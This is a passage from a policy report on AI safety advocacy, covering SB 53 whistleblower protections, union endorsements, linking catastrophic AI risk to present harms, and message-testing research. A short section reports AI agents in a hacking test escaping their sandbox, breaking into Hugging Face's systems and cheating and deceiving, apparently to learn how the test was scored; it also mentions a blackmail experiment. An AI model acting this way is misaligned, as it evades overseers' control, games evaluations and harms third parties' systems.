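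Another obstacle is that SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the potential harm meets its high threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI pointed out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem to fall short, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law protects someone who reports that a single person is in serious danger. The federal bill sets no minimum number of victims.

Both measures address part of the problem that OpenAI's exit agreements exposed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities. Under the federal bill, nobody could sign away the right to report or be forced to take a dispute to private arbitration first. In its announcement of the bill, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons blamed AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements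 for discouraging people from talking to the government.

But neither measure protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. The Right to Warn signatories had wanted that protection as a last resort, and the legislators instead protected employees who warn officials.

### An engineer with a hidden test result

Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it can guide an amateur through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. Her managers release the model anyway. In their published risk summary, they leave out her test and claim that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons.

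California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking, and before SB 53 she would have had trouble naming a law the company had broken. Federal law offered little more. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report matters such as securities or shareholder fraud.

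SB 53 requires the risk summary and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer can now report a violation if she has reasonable cause to believe one occurred. She doesn't have to show that anybody is likely to die. She can write to the Attorney General or call the state's whistleblower hotline. She can also use the anonymous internal channel that every large frontier developer must have, and the company must update her each month on its investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

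If the company fires her, she can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. Meanwhile, she can ask a judge for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would scare her colleagues out of speaking up.

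Small changes to the story would leave her with much less protection. If she were a contractor hired to attack the model, SB 53 would not cover her, though the federal bill would. If the company published everything honestly and its own framework allowed it to release the model without fixing the problem, she would have no violation to report. She would instead have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger on the scale that SB 53 requires, which is much harder to judge from one laboratory test. A colleague in marketing who saw the same result could not rely on that part of the law, because it covers only employees responsible for safety incidents.

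Her report might not change much, either. The company might have to pay a penalty for the misleading summary, but the model could stay on sale. LawAI noted that the Attorney General would have no clear mandate to intervene if the company had broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which LawAI called meagre for companies of this size, though a lawsuit could cost the company more. Her report would also be exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Attorney General must send the Legislature an annual summary of such reports, but it will be anonymous, so the public might never learn which company had hidden the test.

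### An argument that doesn't need extinction

People who think talk of human extinction is nonsense can still support whistleblower protections. They only have to believe that companies know more about their products than the public does, that executives sometimes hide bad news, and that nobody should lose a job for reporting it. Progressives already believed this about tobacco companies and Facebook. Many conservatives believe it too. The federal bill's six original Senate sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the bill in June 2025, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

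The federal bill would also do more than SB 53 for people who worry about present harms. It covers any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, so it should protect an employee who reports that a hiring system illegally discriminates against older applicants. She would not have to prove that the employer had broken the law. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, raising the problem in good faith would be enough. The bill also deals with the theft of advanced AI, including by foreign governments, which mainly concerns people who worry about catastrophe. The AI safety and AI ethics camps of 2023 could both have used this law without agreeing on what matters most.

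The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the clause in SB 53. They said that it rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry, that existing law already protects people who report illegal acts, and that researchers working on something new often disagree about what is dangerous. An employee might sincerely report a danger that most of her colleagues think is imaginary.

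Newsom's expert panel had already given a reason to protect reports of more than illegal acts, noting that a company can do something risky, such as releasing a model without following its own safety policy, without breaking any law. SB 53 has partly solved that problem by making large developers' published frameworks binding. The protection for reports of danger therefore matters most for risks that the framework didn't anticipate. Informed people are also most likely to disagree about those risks, so the business groups had a point about vagueness. But an employee who had to be certain of a danger before reporting it would often report it too late.

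Whistleblower protection can't do much by itself. An employee can report only what somebody in the company has noticed, so protection doesn't help if a developer never tests for a dangerous ability or misreads the result. This is a particular problem for people who fear losing control of very capable AI, because a model that deceives its developers would probably deceive the potential whistleblower too. Protection works best alongside rules that make companies run tests and publish the results, since an employee can then point to the rule her company broke.

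SB 53's clause is now in force. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met both thresholds for a large frontier developer and so had to provide the anonymous channel. SB 1047's clause never took effect because Newsom vetoed the bill, and New York legislators dropped theirs from the final RAISE Act. The federal bill has made no visible progress. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) listed its introduction on 15 May 2025 as the latest action. The National Whistleblower Center still treated passing the bill as a goal in an article by Smulison. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

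### What the unions endorsed

SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, had about 160,000 members and more experience fighting over AI than almost any other union. Its 2023 strike had forced studios to get performers' informed consent before making digital copies of them. The union stayed out of the debate on SB 1047 while the bill was in the Legislature, then wrote to Newsom in September 2024 urging him to sign it.

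The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published the letter. The union accurately described the bill as a duty to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It said performers cared because people had used AI to make pornographic deepfakes of its members and steal their likenesses. SB 1047 was not designed to solve either problem, but the union called it "a measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public.

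SAG-AFTRA was already getting separate laws to protect its members' likenesses, so it didn't need SB 1047 for that. The same month, SAG-AFTRA announced, Newsom signed two such bills at the union's headquarters: AB 2602, which requires performers' informed consent for digital replicas, and AB 1836, which protects the likenesses of dead performers. The union's support for SB 1047 looks more like solidarity, or a bet that a first big law would make California readier to regulate AI, than an attempt to get something specific for actors.

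More than 125 Hollywood figures followed with their own open letter, in which they wrote that the bill wasn't about protecting artists, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. The actor Mark Ruffalo, however, combined terrorism, deepfakes and AI that can "steal jobs" in his appeal for the bill, as Crimmins reported in *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*. According to that article's subheading, SB 1047 would further limit deepfakes.

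The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has about two million members, also supported SB 1047. In 2025, SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and a council of ironworkers' unions registered support for SB 53.

The federation and the ironworkers had signed a joint letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, published by Encode (2025). The other 32 signatories included the Future of Life Institute, several AI research groups and Kokotajlo. The letter argues that the bill's cost is small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophic harm. It discusses safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers at length, but never mentions layoffs or the treatment of workers by automated systems. In the letter, then, the unions gave the same reasons for supporting the bill as the AI safety groups did.

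However, a signature on a joint letter is weak evidence of how much a union cares. Signing takes almost no effort, and a union may sign because it wants the same partners to help with its own bills later. SAG-AFTRA's letter is better evidence because the union wrote separately and drew on its members' experience, although it used harms to performers to argue for a law about other harms.

### What the unions wanted for themselves

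Unions' own demands on AI mostly concerned how employers use it. In a statement to the Senate, SEIU (2023) said that electronic monitoring and automated management were already widespread. An automated management system might set a cleaner's schedule, measure how fast she works and recommend firing her.

California's unions campaigned in 2025 for SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire them. Unions of nurses, teachers, firefighters, school employees, communications workers and stage crews joined a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. EFF (2025) published the letter on 3 October, days after he signed SB 53. He vetoed SB 7 later that month.

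Few of the unions in the SB 7 letter appear under their own names on the committee's list of SB 53 supporters. Their absence suggests that they put more effort into SB 7, the bill that would have changed their members' working lives. It doesn't mean they opposed SB 53, since some belong to the labor federation and may have left the matter to it.

SB 53 could not have replaced SB 7, because it covers only frontier developers, and the employers that use automated management are usually hospitals, warehouses or school districts. A hospital can treat a nurse badly with a simple scheduling program that falls far below SB 53's computing threshold. SB 53 also doesn't require notice of layoffs caused by AI or give people control over digital copies of their face or voice.

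The bill includes a few minor provisions for organised labour. It sets up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and three of the members must represent unions in affected industries. The group must also consider how the cluster could give priority to the state's current public employees. It will start work only if the Legislature funds it.

Unions and AI safety groups had more in common on enforcement. Unions have long seen employers punish people who complain, so they had good reason to support whistleblower protection, even for complaints about biological weapons. In a 2023 statement, SEIU had also called for liability for those who profit from AI. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for disasters they had failed to take proper precautions against, but not for firing workers or cutting their hours. Lovely described the fight over the bill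 as one between AI's capitalists and a coalition of "civil society groups, workers, and the broader public". That was a reasonable account of who took which side, though workers would have gained little from the bill at work. Constantin reported that by 2026 unions and technology employees were helping to fund the same super PAC, Guardrails Alliance.

The interests of the unions and the AI safety groups differ most over jobs. A model could pass every test that the safety groups want, refuse to help with weapons, obey its developer perfectly and still replace half the staff of a call centre. Safety rules might even speed up job losses, since employers would be more willing to give work to a system they trusted. Slowing the development of more capable models would give workers time to bargain and researchers time to make the models safer, but none of the frontier safety bills that these unions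 endorsed would have limited how capable models could become.

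## How were catastrophic risks tied to harms people already see?

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 by pointing to deepfakes of its members, although the bill was about much larger disasters. AI safety groups often argued in a similar way, using present harms, the damage AI is already said to cause. The events these groups fear most have never happened, but many voters have a child who talks to a chatbot or a friend whose photograph was used in fake pornography. Campaigners listed present harms beside catastrophic risks, began with them and worked up to catastrophe, or campaigned on them alone, hoping the public would then pay attention to catastrophic risks too.

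### Putting both dangers on one list

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, listed catastrophic risks alongside more familiar harms. Writing to eight members of Congress after the quarrel over the pause letter, the two groups went straight from algorithmic bias, disinformation and lost jobs to chemical weapons and AI that people could no longer control. They asked Congress to reject "the false choice" between documented harms and potentially catastrophic ones. People outside the safety movement used the phrase too, including Okezue Bell, a youth activist who harshly criticised effective altruism in a statement to the Senate.

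The policy in the letter matched the list. The groups wanted a federal licensing system that would let a company release an advanced model only after showing that the model was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable". Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons, so even someone who cared only about biased software would have gained something.

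Other lists of harms came with proposals that would do less for people already harmed. According to CyberScoop, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* mentioned unemployment, loss of human control and possible existential harm. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would not help a translator who has lost her work to a model already on sale.

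### Starting with what people recognise

In May 2024 Encode Justice published *AI 2030*, a platform of 22 goals for world leaders (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). It starts with a fake audio recording that spread two days before an election in Slovakia and seemed to show a party leader planning to buy votes. It then covers deepfake pornography, lonely teenagers who confide in chatbots, a British exam algorithm that marked down students from poor areas, and the wrongful arrests of Black Americans after facial recognition errors. The fifth and last part covers AI-assisted biological weapons and rogue systems. It also contains the most ambitious demand, a global authority that would set safety standards for foundation models (the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT) and track large movements of computing hardware.

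The order suited the audience. In Semafor's *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, Encode's policy director, Adam Billen, said that deepfakes and disinformation felt the most direct of young people's worries. The order may also have helped with older critics. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the angry reply to the pause letter, signed *AI 2030*, alongside Daniel Kokotajlo and the head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, though her signature doesn't show which of the platform's 22 goals won her over.

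Revanur and colleagues connected catastrophic risks to existing harms by saying that harms would "only proliferate" as AI became more capable. This is convincing for deepfakes, which get harder to detect as the software improves, but less so for bias. A facial recognition system that picks out the wrong man does harm because it works badly, whereas the danger from a model that guides someone through making a pathogen comes from its capability.

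In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Sneha Revanur said she used to worry that people would trust software that wasn't good enough. Now she worries that society underestimates how good it will become. In both cases people hand authority to systems they can't properly check, which is probably the strongest link between the harms at the start of *AI 2030* and those at the end.

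### Leaving the catastrophe out

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute paid for an $8 million advertising campaign in the United States. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) described two of the advertisements. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines can't raise children. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. Her son had taken his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, and she had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, later settling out of court.

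The institute had gathered signatures for its ban on superintelligence only months before, but neither advertisement, as Combs described them, mentioned the subject. A parent moved by the first one would have good reason to support a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, but no particular reason to care about SB 53.

### From court algorithms to bioweapons

Encode has used more of these approaches than any other group, and its language has changed a lot. Encode Justice dates its founding to July 2020, when Revanur, then 15, campaigned against a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in the justice system. Voters rejected the measure by 13 points. The Hindu later quoted her describing the group as a movement for "human rights and justice under AI". Its members testified in favour of limits on facial recognition. A list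 of the problems it had taken on since 2020 put "potential catastrophic risk" last.

Friends had failed to persuade Revanur that far more powerful AI was coming. She told 80,000 Hours that she changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year of college and she began using it every day.

Encode adjusted its tone from one campaign to the next. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Sunny Gandhi blamed "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street", a line Encode featured on its website. The following year, the group fought OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future" in Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions*. Billen sounded much milder after SB 53 became law. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) repeated his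 remark that state regulation "doesn't have to hinder AI progress".

By 2025 Encode was also addressing present harms through separate laws. The same year that SB 53 passed, it helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made deepfake pornography a federal crime. This approach is clearer than that of *AI 2030*, because each law can be judged on what it does and no one has to present a frontier safety bill as a way to stop deepfakes.

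Encode's *Our values and priorities*, from 2026, reverses the order of *AI 2030*. It puts preventing catastrophe first, followed by keeping children and families safe online and preventing extreme concentrations of power. Algorithmic bias, the cause that started the group, is not one of the three headings. It is also missing from the recent victories listed on Encode's home page, which include three state laws on frontier models and a rule on AI in nuclear launches. The group now says it wants to make AI work "for the American people" and calls itself "pro-human pro-AI". That language suits lobbying both parties better than the language of a justice movement would.

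Illinois's SB 315, the newest of the three state laws, requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. In a news report on Encode's website, State Representative Daniel Didech said that there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and that someone had used AI to attack a municipal water utility. An attack on a water utility is a small version of the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent. Legislators could therefore link it directly to catastrophic risk, while campaigners who started with deepfakes had to explain why the same law was relevant.

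### Creators and children

Wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to convince elite institutions that AI might destroy humanity. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that safety groups were now recruiting people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. ControlAI did so because a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

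ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science channel run by the author Hank Green. The episode was watched by 1.8 million people. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His doubt may have made him more credible to viewers, but it was not a view that a campaigner against extinction would have wanted him to express.

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators, required 60% of their posts to be about how AI affects society. Those posts could cover extinction or automation at work. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks mostly about jobs to an audience that is about 70% women. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

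Creators can make a laboratory result feel like a present harm. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic blackmail experiment, apparently the one in the California committee's analysis of SB 53, but it flopped. He found another detail in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The experiment was staged and nobody was in danger, but the new title replaced a technical finding with a familiar crime.

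In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had written the extinction statement, supported creators who called for a global slowdown in AI development. Their channels had more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people will subscribe to several of them, so the true audience is smaller. The center also ran a contest for songs about living with AI, including romance with a chatbot or a machine that takes the singer's job. The winning song was about machines taking over art-making, and the third-prize song was about building something that people can no longer control.

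Stories about children need more care, because the people telling them have usually lost someone. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode works with child-safety groups and with mothers whose children died after using AI companions, without "putting words in their mouth". The partners expect help in return. When one asks Encode to support a child-safety bill, Calvin checks how it would affect free speech. Encode also keeps a clear internal list of things it won't support.

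Some civil-rights advocates dislike the result. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money behind the rival AI camps had polarised the field when civil rights needed more attention. Yet her organisation's logo appears among the endorsements of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside those of parents' groups, the American Federation of Teachers, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

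### The argument for side roads

The fullest case for this strategy is *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The essay describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew at most a couple of hundred people, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. It then describes a hypothetical family in Ohio who could want more control over AI companies without believing in superintelligence. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and the other wants to leave college for a construction job.

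John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that extinction was still his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, who organises the left for Humans First, sees problems with jobs, surveillance and children's safety as symptoms of a group of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. He thinks people concerned about extinction are looking at the same problem from another angle.

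McCoy's diagnosis is useful for building a coalition because each member can keep pressing its own complaint. But it leaves out the fear that even an accountable company could lose control of its model.

The main objection came from Anton Leicht, the commentator who defended the draft federal law that safety groups called industry capture. He told Transformer he worries that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will end up dropping existential risk. He also thinks that popular demands don't always make good policy, and that the safety movement could lose its reputation for expertise if it campaigns clumsily. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. The essay adds that existential risk was already at the bottom of the public's list of AI worries, so campaigners had little to lose by making it part of a larger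 cause.

That is a good reason to try something new, but it doesn't show that the larger movement would address existential risk once it had won. A coalition of parents and office workers could get strong laws on chatbots and layoffs and then stop campaigning.

### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Some advocates respond that the law may keep expanding after the public has lost interest. Their favourite precedent is the British case of Molly Russell, a teenager who took her own life after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. Her father spoke publicly about what the platforms' algorithms had shown her, and a coroner later found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. People who had blamed bad posts, or had thought the problem was a matter for parents, began to see it as a result of how companies designed their products.

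The Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than self-harm. It requires platforms to deal with illegal content and check users' ages, and it gives powers to a regulator, Ofcom. Ministers can add to the offences that platforms must treat as priorities, and Ofcom can extend its codes of practice, without a new act of Parliament. After people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women, the government moved to bring more AI chatbots under the Act. The Act survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, probably because child safety has support in every large party.

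Advocates of this approach hope that a law on AI and children could grow in the same way. Much of what safety groups want for frontier models, including testing, incident reports and independent audits, would also be useful for chatbots. On this theory, the public pushes for regulation, experts write the rules, and a regulator that began with chatbots is ready when a more dangerous model arrives.

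### Would a chatbot law reach a training run?

A California ballot initiative proposed by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, is one way to test the idea. According to Common Sense Media, companies would have to assess the risks of their systems every year, and independent auditors would report to the state's Attorney General. On paper, this looks a lot like a frontier safety law, and it even includes the outside audits that legislators dropped from SB 53.

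But the audits and annual assessments would look for risks to child safety. Suppose a company trains a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and uses it only for internal research for the first six months. The rules on children's chatbots would not apply during that time, because no child is talking to the model. If the company later puts it into an app for teenagers, the auditor will check whether it encourages self-harm or pretends to be in love with them. A model could pass that audit and still be very good at virology. SB 53, by contrast, covers the company because of the computing power it used in training, and requires reports on the risks of internal use.

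A chatbot law could affect training indirectly. A company that has to stop its product from making children emotionally dependent may need to train it differently, and lawsuits might make the company more cautious in general. But neither the law nor the lawsuits would let an official inspect a dangerous model before release or delay the training of the next one.

The British law has not given anyone that power either. Ofcom's remit has widened to cover more online harms, and chatbots as well as social media, but it still applies to services that the public uses. Regulating what a laboratory does before it has any users would need a different kind of law, and Britain's long-promised AI bill has stalled. An American version might be even harder to widen, since California's Legislature generally can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it.

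Expertise from regulating present harms could carry over to catastrophic risks. Officials who have spent two years reading chatbot audits would know more about AI than officials who haven't, though perhaps not about the catastrophic dangers. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, is about companionship, minors and emotional harm. The commission's staff would have to start almost from the beginning on biological weapons. When Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was helping states build the capacity to regulate, she was talking about California's and New York's frontier laws. Illinois then went further than either by adding audits. Its law grew out of an earlier one, but that one was already about catastrophe.

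### When attention stays with the first harm

Revanur herself thinks that governments respond to crises and tend to "over-anchor" to the latest one. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, made officials take AI more seriously, but she told 80,000 Hours that they mostly thought about cyberattacks. They gave less attention to cheap steps to prepare for an engineered pandemic. If officials struggle to extend their concern from one catastrophic risk to another, they will probably find it harder to extend it from chatbots that harm teenagers to rogue models.

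Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, raised a related problem in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. He was glad that policymakers cared about children but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". A company under pressure may also find that harm to children is the easiest problem to settle. Before OpenAI backed its own children's safety measure, its lobbyists had opposed a similar bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In March 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw its measure, saying that the protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

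Campaigners can reply that California passed a law on companion chatbots and SB 53 in the same year, so concern for children at least didn't crowd out concern about catastrophe. The fight over preemption gives them better evidence. Revanur credits bereaved mothers, religious conservatives and musicians afraid of voice cloning with helping to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. She is describing her own coalition's success, and she admits that it is much easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a proposal. These groups were mostly defending laws about the present harms that worried them, but a broad federal ban would have overridden the frontier laws too, so they helped protect those as well.

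Some parents worry about catastrophic risk directly. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported for CNN on parents who fear that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. The article opens with Molly Kinder, who saw apocalyptic warnings about AI while walking home.

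## Which messages work in tests, and with whom?

Campaigners who began with chatbots and deepfakes assumed that most people would respond better to familiar harms than to talk of extinction, but they had little evidence either way. Since late 2025, several organisations have run message tests, which are surveys, experiments or focus groups that compare how people respond to different arguments. Extinction came last in the two tests that ranked it against a range of other harms. A different harm came first in each, partly because the researchers measured different things.

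Suppose a nurse in Michigan sees an advertisement about chatbots that harm teenagers. She may become more worried about AI, which is a change in concern. She may find the advertisement more persuasive than one about lost jobs, which is a preference between messages. She may tell a pollster that she supports a law on chatbots, or go further and sign a petition for it. One of these outcomes often occurs without the others. Many worried people never act, and people can favour a law without caring enough to vote for a candidate because of it.

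### Eighteen messages, four at a time

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) measured which messages people preferred. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In a footnote to readers in the AI safety community, they write that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". That makes their finding that extinction persuades hardly anyone else more credible. But the finding also suited them, because they argue for campaigning on familiar harms.

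On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

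They used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The method makes people choose between messages because those who rate them one by one tend to give nearly all of them high marks.

The arithmetic is simple. With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, there were 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 for each message. The most basic score is:

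(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, people choose a message about jobs as the best 1,300 times and as the worst 500 times. Its score is (1,300 − 500) ÷ 3,543, or 0.23. A message about extinction that they choose as the best 600 times and as the worst 1,200 times scores −0.17. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as the best about 886 times and as the worst about as often, for a score near zero. Researchers often use a statistical model instead of this simple count, but they read the results in much the same way.

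Respondents pick one best and one worst message in each question, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to roughly zero. Some must score below zero, even if all of them made people eager to sign something. A low score for extinction means that people preferred other messages, not that this one put them off. The survey also had no comparison group that read nothing, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind.

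Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had more similar scores than those on any other topic, which suggests that the topic works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, though a single message about an AI therapist accounted for most of mental health's low score.

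Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last with most groups. It did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the wording, but acknowledged that they had tested only a few of the possible messages.

Messages about weapons tested better than messages about extinction. This helps anyone promoting a frontier safety bill, because they can describe the bill accurately without mentioning extinction. But the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, a theme much closer to what Guardrails Alliance and other progressive groups were saying.

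### Three reasons extinction might be hard to hear

Trippenbach and colleagues proposed three psychological barriers, one of which is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the information or holding more tightly to what they already believe. A campaigner who says everyone will die may therefore get attention only briefly.

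Another barrier is exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. In the old story about the chessboard, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third, and so on, without realising that the last square alone will require more than nine quintillion grains. Some arguments for urgency depend on AI systems helping to build better ones, which then improve faster still. Someone who expects steady progress will find those scenarios far-fetched.

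The researchers also pointed to the self-reference effect, in which people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture one but also make it look like fiction.

The researchers borrowed all three ideas from work on other subjects and said they had no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. One of the ideas, avoidance of death, also fits their own evidence poorly. Their leading example of a story that moved the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, which is a deeply painful reminder of death for a parent. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them tested better than messages about extinction.

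Self-reference explains both results better, because parents can imagine losing a child and everyone has seen pictures of war. The researchers also used it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seemed to be an exception and did affect public opinion. Its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If that explanation is right, people ignore warnings about extinction mainly because they can't picture it, and a real event might change that.

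Google searches fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even when the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. In August 2025, after the news about Raine, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. But searching takes little effort, and the researchers warned that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting activism.

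### The Hugging Face incident

The public got something to picture in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported after a brief independent investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents cheated, deceived and conspired along the way, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

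The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. It ran dial tests, in which focus group members register their reactions moment by moment as they listen to a script. It held sessions on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results but omits the funder, the number of participants and the scores.

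Engagious planned to win listeners' trust by discussing problems they already recognised, then introduce catastrophic risks. In July it supported its case for those risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" because listeners no longer treated future dangers as scaremongering.

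It is a little surprising that liberals believed the executives, because Democrats have come to distrust AI companies more than Republicans do. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points (Axios, 2026). Liberals may have heard the warnings as admissions, which people tend to believe even from someone they dislike. Still, it is hard for a progressive campaigner to persuade an audience by quoting Altman on the danger and then arguing that nobody should trust him. The Hugging Face story avoids this problem because listeners only have to accept that the attack happened.

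The attack can't be credited with all of the improvement between July and August, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with an argument that AI is dehumanising. The old claim hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them. The new argument scored much better, especially with liberals. The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films and *Star Trek* episodes. Without a randomised comparison, nobody can say how much each change helped.

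The test also gave the safety argument rather weak opposition. The optimistic script promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, along with an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, and participants didn't believe much of it. In a real campaign, the industry could reply that the agents were in a hacking test, that the companies had learned from it, and that a break-in is a long way from human extinction. Engagious' summary doesn't mention any such reply.

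### A longer argument, and a friendlier audience

Respondents in a best-worst survey read only one sentence about extinction. That is a poor way to present an argument that its supporters take a whole book to make, so it is useful to know how people respond to a longer version.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a conversation between two speakers and audience questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards for the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something nearly as bad. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of about three people.

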